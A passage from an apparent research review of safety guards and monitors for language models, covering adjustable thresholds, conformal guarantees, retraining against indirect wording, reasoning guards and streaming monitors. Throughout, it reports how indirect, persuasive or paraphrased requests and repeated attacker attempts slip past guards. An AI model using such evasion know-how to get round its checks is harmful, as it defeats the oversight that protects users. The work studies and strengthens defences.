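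*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a guard that gives each request or answer a risk score from 0 to 100. An operator flags scores of 20 and above for strict enforcement, 40 and above for moderate, and 60 and above for loose. The paper notes that platforms differ in how strict they are. X permits consensual adult content if users label it properly, while some Reddit communities restrict it.

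They also built a test set, FlexBench, in which the correct label changes with the level of strictness. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 0.83 under strict enforcement to 0.67 under loose enforcement, even with a separate threshold for each level. FlexGuard's fell from 0.84 to 0.78. Some of each drop is due to the test set, because half of the prompts count as harmful under the strict rules but only a quarter under the loose ones. That change alone would lower the F1 of a guard with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate from 0.90 to 0.82. The change was the same for both guards, so FlexGuard's smaller drop is a real advantage.

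Adjustable strictness is useful when operators disagree about what to block. It is less likely to help with soft wording, because FlexBench's severity scale depends partly on how clear the user's intent is. A request with a hidden aim can therefore score lower than a blunt request for the same thing, and an operator would have to choose a strict setting to catch it.

Another option is to send uncertain cases to a slower model or a person. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for text and images whose error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it referred the half of cases it was least confident about. The error rate in the referred half must have been about 29%, so the guard's confidence helped identify likely errors. But referring half of a million requests is expensive, and the method still misses harmful requests that the guard classifies as safe with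 high confidence.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Developers usually choose a threshold from past data and hope it works on new requests. Conformal calibration instead guarantees a limit on the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer scores 999 harmless messages and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. If a new harmless message comes from the same source, it is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks when added to the list. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

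*ConformalGuard* tested conformal calibration in October 2026 on phishing detectors built from BERT, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the method stayed within the limit, while other methods missed the target by an average of about 1.2 percentage points. The guarantee covers only false alarms and does not make the detector better at telling phishing from legitimate email.

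A guarantee on missed attacks is harder to get because it requires labelled attacks. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, November 2026) provides one for general-purpose models used as guards. Many of these models return a verdict without a usable score, so the researchers vary the guard's written instructions instead of adjusting a threshold. They test candidate instructions on labelled attacks, calculate an upper limit on the true miss rate of each, and keep only those whose limit is below the target. They then choose the one that passes the most harmless inputs.

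Strong guarantees need a lot of data. With 20 candidates and a 10% overall chance of error, even a candidate that misses nothing must be tested on 51 attacks to certify a miss rate below 10%, and on 528 to certify one below 1%.

The guarantee can also be expensive in false alarms. On BIPIA, a test of instructions hidden in documents, the researchers' adaptive method with GPT-5.4-mini gave these results:

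| Permitted miss rate | Attacks missed in the test | Harmless inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

The method's guarantee held each time, but at the 10% target it blocked 22% of the harmless inputs. It was also far stricter than the target required.

These guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test data. Jawad and colleagues warn that a new mix of attacks, different users or an updated model can invalidate the guarantees, which also don't cover attackers who adapt to the guard. Even a change in wording is enough to break the assumption, so a developer who calibrated WildGuard on Karne's blunt requests could certify a miss rate that is far too low for the indirect ones.

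False-alarm guarantees have a similar weakness. A threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt can produce many false alarms on another, as Mishra and colleagues found with probes.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies guards for tool calls, found that violations under a fixed threshold increased as the data shifted further. It recommends measuring the shift and recalibrating before the error rate exceeds the limit. This is fairly practical for false alarms, since most traffic is harmless, but recalibrating for missed requests requires fresh examples of harmful ones, which a deployed product doesn't record.

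### When a perfect guard can exist

A perfect guard would block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one, which would remove the trade-off. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves that if a language model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether the policy forbids any given text.

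If an algorithm can decide the policy, a guard can run it. To prove the converse, suppose a perfect guard exists. To check any text, a program could search through the model's possible prompts and random choices until it found a combination that produces the text, then use the guard's verdict. This would decide the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have a perfect guard.

A policy is decidable if an algorithm can enforce it without error, as with a ban on a list of phrases. A ban on all computer programs that would ever perform a harmful action is undecidable, because an algorithm that enforced it without error could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Every guard for an undecidable policy misclassifies infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden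 must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

The theorem does not set a minimum error rate in practice, because even infinitely many texts can be so rare that a guard almost never encounters them. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones at a rate as close to zero as desired. Such a guard passes the permitted texts in a finite set that covers nearly all use and blocks everything else. For an undecidable policy, there is no general method for building such guards.

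Real language models stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. A perfect guard therefore exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it. This means the theorem cannot explain why Llama Guard 3 lets through 79% of the flipped requests at a 10% false-positive rate. It does rule out a general promise of perfect enforcement. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies state which error rate they tolerate, for which users and against which attackers.

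### Which error is worse

Jawad and colleagues argue that missed attacks are the more serious error because a miss can expose the system to an attack, while a wrongly blocked request mainly makes the system less usable.

Amer and colleagues argue that blocking an answer isn't always safe, because the answer could have contained a warning, a remedy or an argument that exposes a flaw in the policy, and users cannot see what they lost. They present these as possibilities and don't report a case in which a guard caused such harm. The objection is strongest for services that people turn to in trouble. Blocking a joke does little harm, but someone who asks about a drug overdose and gets no answer may be in danger.

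In WildGuard's results, moving from a 5% to a 10% false-positive rate adds 83 wrong flags for each additional catch, so the move makes sense only if a miss is at least 83 times as bad as a wrong flag. That may well be true of detailed help with a weapon that could kill many people, but it is much less plausible for insults in a game. An extra catch has no benefit if the target model would have refused the request anyway.

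Determined attackers strengthen the case for strictness because they can keep trying. Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts per attack on guards built from GPT-4o-mini. With instructions from a standard prompt optimiser, 80% of attacks got past the guard at least once within 40 attempts. With instructions certified for a 10% miss rate, at most 7% did, even after 100 attempts. But the certified instructions blocked 42% of the harmless inputs in the main test, a rate few consumer products could accept.

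In the medical comparison, OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of the harmful queries and almost none of the harmless ones, while ShieldGemma blocked over 98% of the harmful queries and 1.3% of the harmless ones. With a million queries, 0.5% of them harmful, ShieldGemma would catch about 2,600 more harmful queries than OpenAI's service and wrongly block about 13,000 more harmless ones. Five wrong blocks per extra catch seems acceptable if the harmful queries could lead to serious injury and blocked patients can still reach a nurse. It is harder to defend if patients use the service because they have nobody else to ask. The benchmark tested each guard together with a target model, so some of the catches may be the model's own refusals.

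A product can use different thresholds for different kinds of harm. In the first example, a 10% false-positive rate on all traffic would produce 99,500 wrong flags. If the operator applied that setting only to 20,000 requests about biology, it would produce at most 2,000. Students and researchers would receive most of these and be blocked far more often than other users.

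## Retraining and redesigning guards

Loosening the threshold cannot correct a guard that scores softly worded harmful requests as less harmful than harmless ones. Developers can instead change the guard's training data or how it reaches a verdict. When Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on reworded requests, the guard's recall on indirect requests that Gemma answers rose from 24% to as much as 98%, depending on the training set. However, with several of the training sets, the guard also learned a new false rule about wording.

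### How Karne retrained Qwen3Guard

Karne split the 647 harmful requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing. Karne kept all versions of a request on the same side of the split, so the guard never trained on another wording of a test request. Karne then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3Guard on each training set using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The results are averages over three training runs, with each threshold reset to flag 1% of ordinary messages.

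The main test used the 105 held-out indirect requests that Gemma answers. Karne also checked each guard for side effects on 2,000 harmless messages rewritten in indirect wording, XSTest's harmless questions that contain alarming words, and the 24 public sets of harmful requests described earlier, five of which use persuasion.

| Training examples | Recall, answered indirect | Harmless indirect flagged | XSTest flagged | Recall, 24 public sets | Recall, persuasive sets |
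|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary messages | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary messages | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless text at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench prompts | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
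| Harmful and harmless text at three levels, plus harmless harm-word requests and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

### The false rule that each training set taught

Karne first retrained the guard on the 450 harmful requests in their original wording and 1,350 ordinary WildChat messages. Recall on the answered indirect requests rose to 42%, but the guard also started flagging 14% of XSTest's harmless questions. Ordinary messages rarely contain words such as "kill", so these words appeared almost entirely under the "unsafe" label, and the guard learned to treat them as signs of harm.

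Karne then replaced the originals with blunt, direct and indirect versions of the same 450 requests. Recall jumped from 42% to 98%, which must be due to the new wordings because the harmless messages and the total number of examples stayed the same. But the guard now flagged 16% of harmless messages in indirect wording. This style had appeared mainly in harmful examples, so the guard learned to treat it as a sign of harm, the reverse of its original mistake. It flagged only 0.7% of harmless messages in their original wording, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary traffic would not have noticed the problem.

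To correct this, Karne rewrote 450 harmless messages at the same three levels and used them in place of the ordinary ones. False alarms on harmless indirect text fell to 1.1%, while recall fell only to 89%. The guard still flagged 9% of XSTest because the harmless examples contained few harm words.

The usual remedy for that problem is to add hard negatives, which are harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 prompts from OR-Bench, all labelled safe. XSTest false alarms fell by only about one percentage point, and average recall on the 24 public sets dropped back to 44%, its level before any retraining. Recall on the persuasive sets was 4%, half the original guard's recall.

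OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect requests on sensitive subjects, which is also how many persuasive harmful requests sound. The guard learned that this style is safe. Recall on Karne's own held-out requests stayed at 91%, so a test on those alone would have suggested that the hard negatives did no damage. (Karne's tables disagree on this guard's false alarms for harmless indirect text, giving 2.1% in one place and 1.6% in another.)

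The damage was far worse when Karne added the OR-Bench prompts to the original harmful requests without reworded versions to counteract them. Recall on answered indirect requests fell to 4%, and the guard caught nothing in the persuasive sets. Some of OR-Bench's "harmless" prompts are probably harmful, as discussed earlier, so mislabelled examples may have contributed to the drop.

For the last training set in the table, Karne took 450 harmless requests containing harm words and rewrote them at all three levels too. Karne also added a distillation term to the training loss, which discourages the new guard from changing the original guard's verdicts on harmless text:

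$$\text{loss} = -\log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) + w \cdot \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}\right)$$

The first part penalises the guard for giving a low probability to the correct label *y* for text *x*. The second part, weighted by *w*, is a penalty based on KL, which measures how far the new guard's label probabilities have moved from the original guard's. This penalty applies only to harmless examples, so training can still change the guard's verdicts on harmful ones.

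Together, the two changes cut XSTest false alarms from 9.4% to 4.8%. The harm-word requests alone reduced them to 6.8%. The whole improvement amounts to about 12 of XSTest's 250 questions, and the confidence intervals overlap. Using 1,500 harm-word requests instead of 450 made almost no difference. Recall on the persuasive sets fell from 36% to 23%, so an operator has to decide whether fewer false alarms on harm words are worth more missed persuasive requests.

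Karne concludes that every style of wording in the training data must appear under both labels, because a guard can otherwise use the style as a shortcut. This applies even to ordinary chat. In another run, where the harmless training examples were all requests with harm words, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary messages scores close to 1. Holding false alarms at 1% required raising the threshold to 0.9995, and the guard then caught only 40% of answered indirect requests. WildGuard treats refusal language as a sign of safety, as described earlier, for a similar reason.

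None of these training sets varied moral framing. By the same logic, a developer who wanted a guard to ignore moral framing would need to train it on both harmful requests presented as fair and sincere questions about fairness. If trained only on the harmful requests, the guard might learn to flag anyone who asks whether it is wrong to keep an abandoned bicycle.

### How far the gains carry over

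Retraining helped much more on Karne's own indirect requests than elsewhere. The last retrained guard in the table caught 88% of the answered indirect requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the original guard caught only 68% even with its threshold loosened to allow 10%. On the 24 public sets, which test unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, retraining helped about as much as doubling the permitted false alarms. The last retrained guard's average recall was 52% at 1% false alarms, and the original guard's was 53% at 2%.

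One reason may be that Claude wrote nearly all the indirect requests, for both training and testing, from the same instructions. The guard may partly have learned to recognise Claude's style of indirectness. The same applies to the harmless indirect messages, so the 1.1% false-positive rate may not hold for indirect messages that people write.

Claude's style cannot explain the gains on persuasive requests, because those sets come from SORRY-Bench. The increase from 8% to 36% is substantial, but the guard still misses nearly two thirds of these requests. Karne did not measure how many harmless persuasive messages the retrained guards flag, so part of the increase could come from flagging persuasive language in general.

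A second guard, Llama Guard 3, showed the same pattern. It originally caught 5% of the answered indirect requests. Training on harmful requests at three levels raised this to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of harmless indirect messages. Adding harmless text at three levels cut those false alarms to 1.3% and kept recall at about 90%. Harm words triggered more false alarms in Llama Guard 3 than in the first guard. Its false alarm rate on XSTest was 30%, or 13% with harm-word requests and distillation.

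Retraining also changed Qwen3Guard's internal harm reading. Before retraining, the average reading for indirect requests that Gemma answers was 0.72 standard deviations lower than for those it refuses. The gap shrank to 0.12 after training on both harmful and harmless text at three levels, but grew to 1.20 after training on the original requests. These changes fit the earlier steering result, in which changing the guard's activations changed its verdicts. The measurement included the 450 training requests, so the gap may be wider for new requests.

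### Guards that write out their reasoning

A guard might recognise implied harm more often if it worked out what the user wants before giving a verdict. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models as guards that do this in *GuardReasoner*. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 correctly labelled examples and had it write the reasoning steps leading to each label. The guards learned to write similar steps before their verdicts. The researchers then collected several outputs from a guard for each example, kept the examples it got right only some of the time, and trained it to prefer the correct outputs.

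The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner had an average F1 of 0.81 on six sets of requests, compared with 0.78 for WildGuard and 0.68 for Llama Guard 3. Reasoning seems to account for part of this lead. After the first training stage, GuardReasoner scored 0.80, while the same Llama model scored 0.66 when trained on the same sources without reasoning. But that comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because a model trained without reasoning on WildGuard's data alone scored 0.74.

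The reasoning adds more computation to each verdict. GuardReasoner generated about 260 tokens per verdict and took 36 milliseconds on one high-end GPU, compared with 17 tokens and 14 milliseconds for the version without reasoning.

The researchers also asked three people to re-label the examples that GuardReasoner got wrong, and showed them its predictions and explanations. With the new labels, its F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.90. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but this procedure favours GuardReasoner because the annotators reviewed only its errors, and a fluent explanation may have persuaded them to agree with it.

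ThinkGuard gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the verdict, even though the guard is presented as "slow-thinking". *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this order as a practical advantage, because users can skip the explanation to save time. Any gain in accuracy has to come from training on written explanations. On four data sets, ThinkGuard's average F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.72 for a version trained on labels alone. It did clearly better on two of the sets and slightly worse on the other two.

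Both studies used standard benchmarks that included some manipulative prompts, but neither compared direct and indirect versions of the same request or tested moral framing separately.

Karne's results for gpt-oss-safeguard are more direct evidence of how reasoning guards handle implied harm. It was the guard least sensitive to wording, but it caught only 55% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers. The retrained Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the held-out ones without writing any reasoning. The comparison favours Qwen3Guard because it had trained on requests in the same style, but it shows that a guard can recognise many implied aims in a single step if its training data includes them.

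Research on target models also suggests that reasoning is not enough. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), when a harmful request was stated word for word, models responded safely in an average of 100% of cases with no surrounding text and 95% with 64,000 tokens of it. When they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces of information, they gave unsafe answers more often, even without the extra text. Some models remained fairly robust, so a failure to recognise implied aims is not inevitable.

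### Guards that reason only during training

Developers have tried to keep the benefits of reasoning without the extra computation of generating it for each request. DT-Guard, a 4-billion-parameter guard from Ant Group, trains on written reasoning but outputs only labels. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the reasoning and labels for about 812,000 training examples, and experts checked some of the disagreements. The guard first labels the intent, then the category of harm, and finally whether the text is safe.

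DT-Guard's average F1 was 0.886 on ten sets of requests, compared with 0.852 for the larger Qwen3Guard-8B. On answers, it scored 0.870 and Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.863. The researchers also tested versions with different training methods:

| Training method | Average F1, requests and answers |
|---|---|
| Labels for category and safety | 0.851 |
| Adding intent labels | 0.856 |
| Adding intent labels and reasoning for every example | 0.828 |
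| Adding intent labels and reasoning for all borderline examples and half of the rest | 0.860 |
| Further training on examples the guard always got wrong | 0.864 |
| Further training on examples the guard sometimes got wrong | 0.878 |

Training the guard on reasoning for every example made it worse. The researchers attribute this to the guard writing out its reasoning during training but having to give labels immediately in use. Most of the improvement came from extra training on difficult examples, while intent labels added only half a percentage point.

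DT-Guard has only three intent labels: normal use, unsafe content without attack techniques, and unsafe prompts that use a jailbreak or similar attack. The labels do not record whether the user stated a harmful aim openly, implied it or defended it as fair. On SORRY-Bench, one of the ten test sets, DT-Guard's F1 was 0.846 and Qwen3Guard-8B's was 0.797, but the paper gives no separate result for persuasive wording.

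LR-Guard's design is more relevant to ambiguous requests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) starts from an existing guard that writes the strongest argument for a harmless reading of a request, then for a harmful one, and compares the two. For the question about riding home without the key, that guard would consider both an owner who lost the key and a thief.

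LR-Guard replaces the three pieces of writing with 32 special tokens, which it processes all at once. Training pushes the activations at these tokens towards those the original guard computes while writing its reasoning. A separate component can turn the activations into readable text on request.

For a single request, LR-Guard took about half a second to give a verdict and quote the unsafe phrases, while the original guard took almost ten seconds. LR-Guard matched or slightly beat the original guard's F1 in most tests, so the faster guard lost little accuracy. An earlier guard, described in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), also replaces written reasoning with internal computation, but performs that computation in sequence.

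The readable explanations are not always reliable. One annotator read 100 of them and found that all three parts kept the original guard's meaning in 72 cases. In 15, the explanation's conclusion differed from the guard's verdict.

Islam and colleagues cite implied intent as one motivation for LR-Guard's design, but they did not test the guard on controlled rewordings or moral appeals. Although LR-Guard considers both readings of a request, its performance still depended on the labels and style of its training data. When trained on WildGuardMix, it caught 96.7% of the jailbreak prompts in another public set and flagged 4% of XSTest, but it also flagged 40% of the harmless prompts in Aegis 2.0, which is labeled differently. A version trained on ToxicChat missed 37% of WildGuardMix's harmful prompts.

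### Monitors that anticipate a harmful answer

Another approach is to watch the target model while it writes and stop it before the harmful part appears. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the target model's activations at each new token and combines three scores:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

Here *f* estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, *c* whether the answer looks supportive or safely limited, and *r* whether it is drifting away from safe answers to similar requests. The settings α and β control how much the last two scores count. AERIC smooths the result over time so that one unusual token is less likely to cause an alarm:

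$$m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

The monitor raises an alarm when *m* reaches a threshold. Its scores use only 387 trainable parameters in total, and running it increased response time by 2.3%, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version.

This study tested implied harm directly, unlike the studies of reasoning guards. It used DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which a reply may be unsafe only because of its context, and Harmful Advice, in which bad advice can sound reasonable. In an invented example of the first kind, a user mentions having had three glasses of wine and a chatbot replies, "You'll be fine to drive home."

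| AUROC | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC, reading Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| WildGuard | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.49 | 0.37 |

AERIC's lead over Qwen3Guard is small, and their confidence intervals overlap on both sets. AERIC's AUROC of 0.71 on DiaSafety is also modest. Adding the score for supportive replies helped especially on Harmful Advice, where it raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84. Without that score, the monitor often confused firm but acceptable advice with harmful advice.

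AERIC's other results look more impressive but are harder to interpret. On HarmBench requests to Qwen3-8B, it raised an alarm within 64 tokens in 64% of cases, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. These figures combine harmful answers with refusals, which may contain nothing harmful to stop. The researchers also set AERIC's threshold to allow up to 10% false alarms on separate calibration data, while the other guards used their built-in verdicts.

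AERIC raised an alarm within eight tokens in 58% of cases, so it may often have been reacting to the request instead of predicting a harmful answer. The tests did not include controlled rewordings or requests with moral justifications, so they do not show whether AERIC has the blind spot that Karne found in monitors that read activations at the end of the request.

### Checking the answer instead of the request

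A guard that reads the answer has more evidence than one that reads only the question, because a useful answer often has to include harmful details that an indirect request can leave out. For example, someone who asks how to ride home without the key may never mention theft, but a useful answer has to include a way to get past the lock.

Checking answers also avoids the redundant catches that Karne identified. The guard can let the target model's output through if it is a refusal or a harmless answer to a suspicious request.

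However, guards are sensitive to wording in answers too. In the experiment by Pinneri and Louizos described earlier, paraphrasing an answer that a guard had confidently labelled unsafe often changed the label to safe. If a user asks for a burglary plan as a story, the answer may also be a story, which a guard may be less likely to flag.

Reasoning does not clearly help guards classify answers either. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that outputs only a label, on several standard sets of answers. Its average F1 was 0.773, compared with 0.766 for a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard. ResponseGuard did better on the two largest text sets, while the reasoning guards scored slightly higher on three smaller ones.

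Two studies look at requests and answers together, but neither shows whether reading answers helps a guard catch softly worded requests. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared the severity of requests and answers in 1,250 exchanges with two commercial models. The answer was usually less severe than the request, but a small share were more severe, sometimes because the model added harmful detail the user hadn't asked for. A guard that reads only requests could not catch that detail. The study did not compare such a guard with one that also reads answers, and leaves that comparison to future work.

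*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) varied whether a filter checked the request, the answer or both. It also compared blocking a flagged answer with rewriting it and checking the new version. Rewriting could suit softly worded requests, because a user with an innocent purpose might still get something useful. But the study did not vary how explicitly users worded their requests.

Karne's data would allow a more direct test. A researcher could run the same guards on Gemma's answers to the 344 requests it refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. Karne's graders have identified which of these answers are harmful, so the guards' recall on the harmful ones would show how much of the gap this method closes. The guards would need to read each answer alongside the indirect request, since the graders had the advantage of seeing the original one. Karne withheld the answers from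 the public release but offers them on request.

A guard that waits for the complete answer before checking it makes the user wait too. If it checks the answer as it appears, the user may still see some harmful text before the guard reacts, and the repeated checks slow the response. In *AERIC*'s tests, running WildGuard after every eight tokens more than tripled the average response time.

Checking the output cannot help when the harm lies entirely in the user's purpose. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, a robot turns on the stove whether the user wants to cook dinner or hurt a pet. A monitor that tracked only the robot's movements could not tell the two requests apart, although one that also detected the pet on the stove could recognise the danger. The same problem arises when a chatbot writes a polite message that somebody intends to use in a fraud. The guard has to judge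 such requests from the user's words and the surrounding context, where softly worded requests give it the least evidence.
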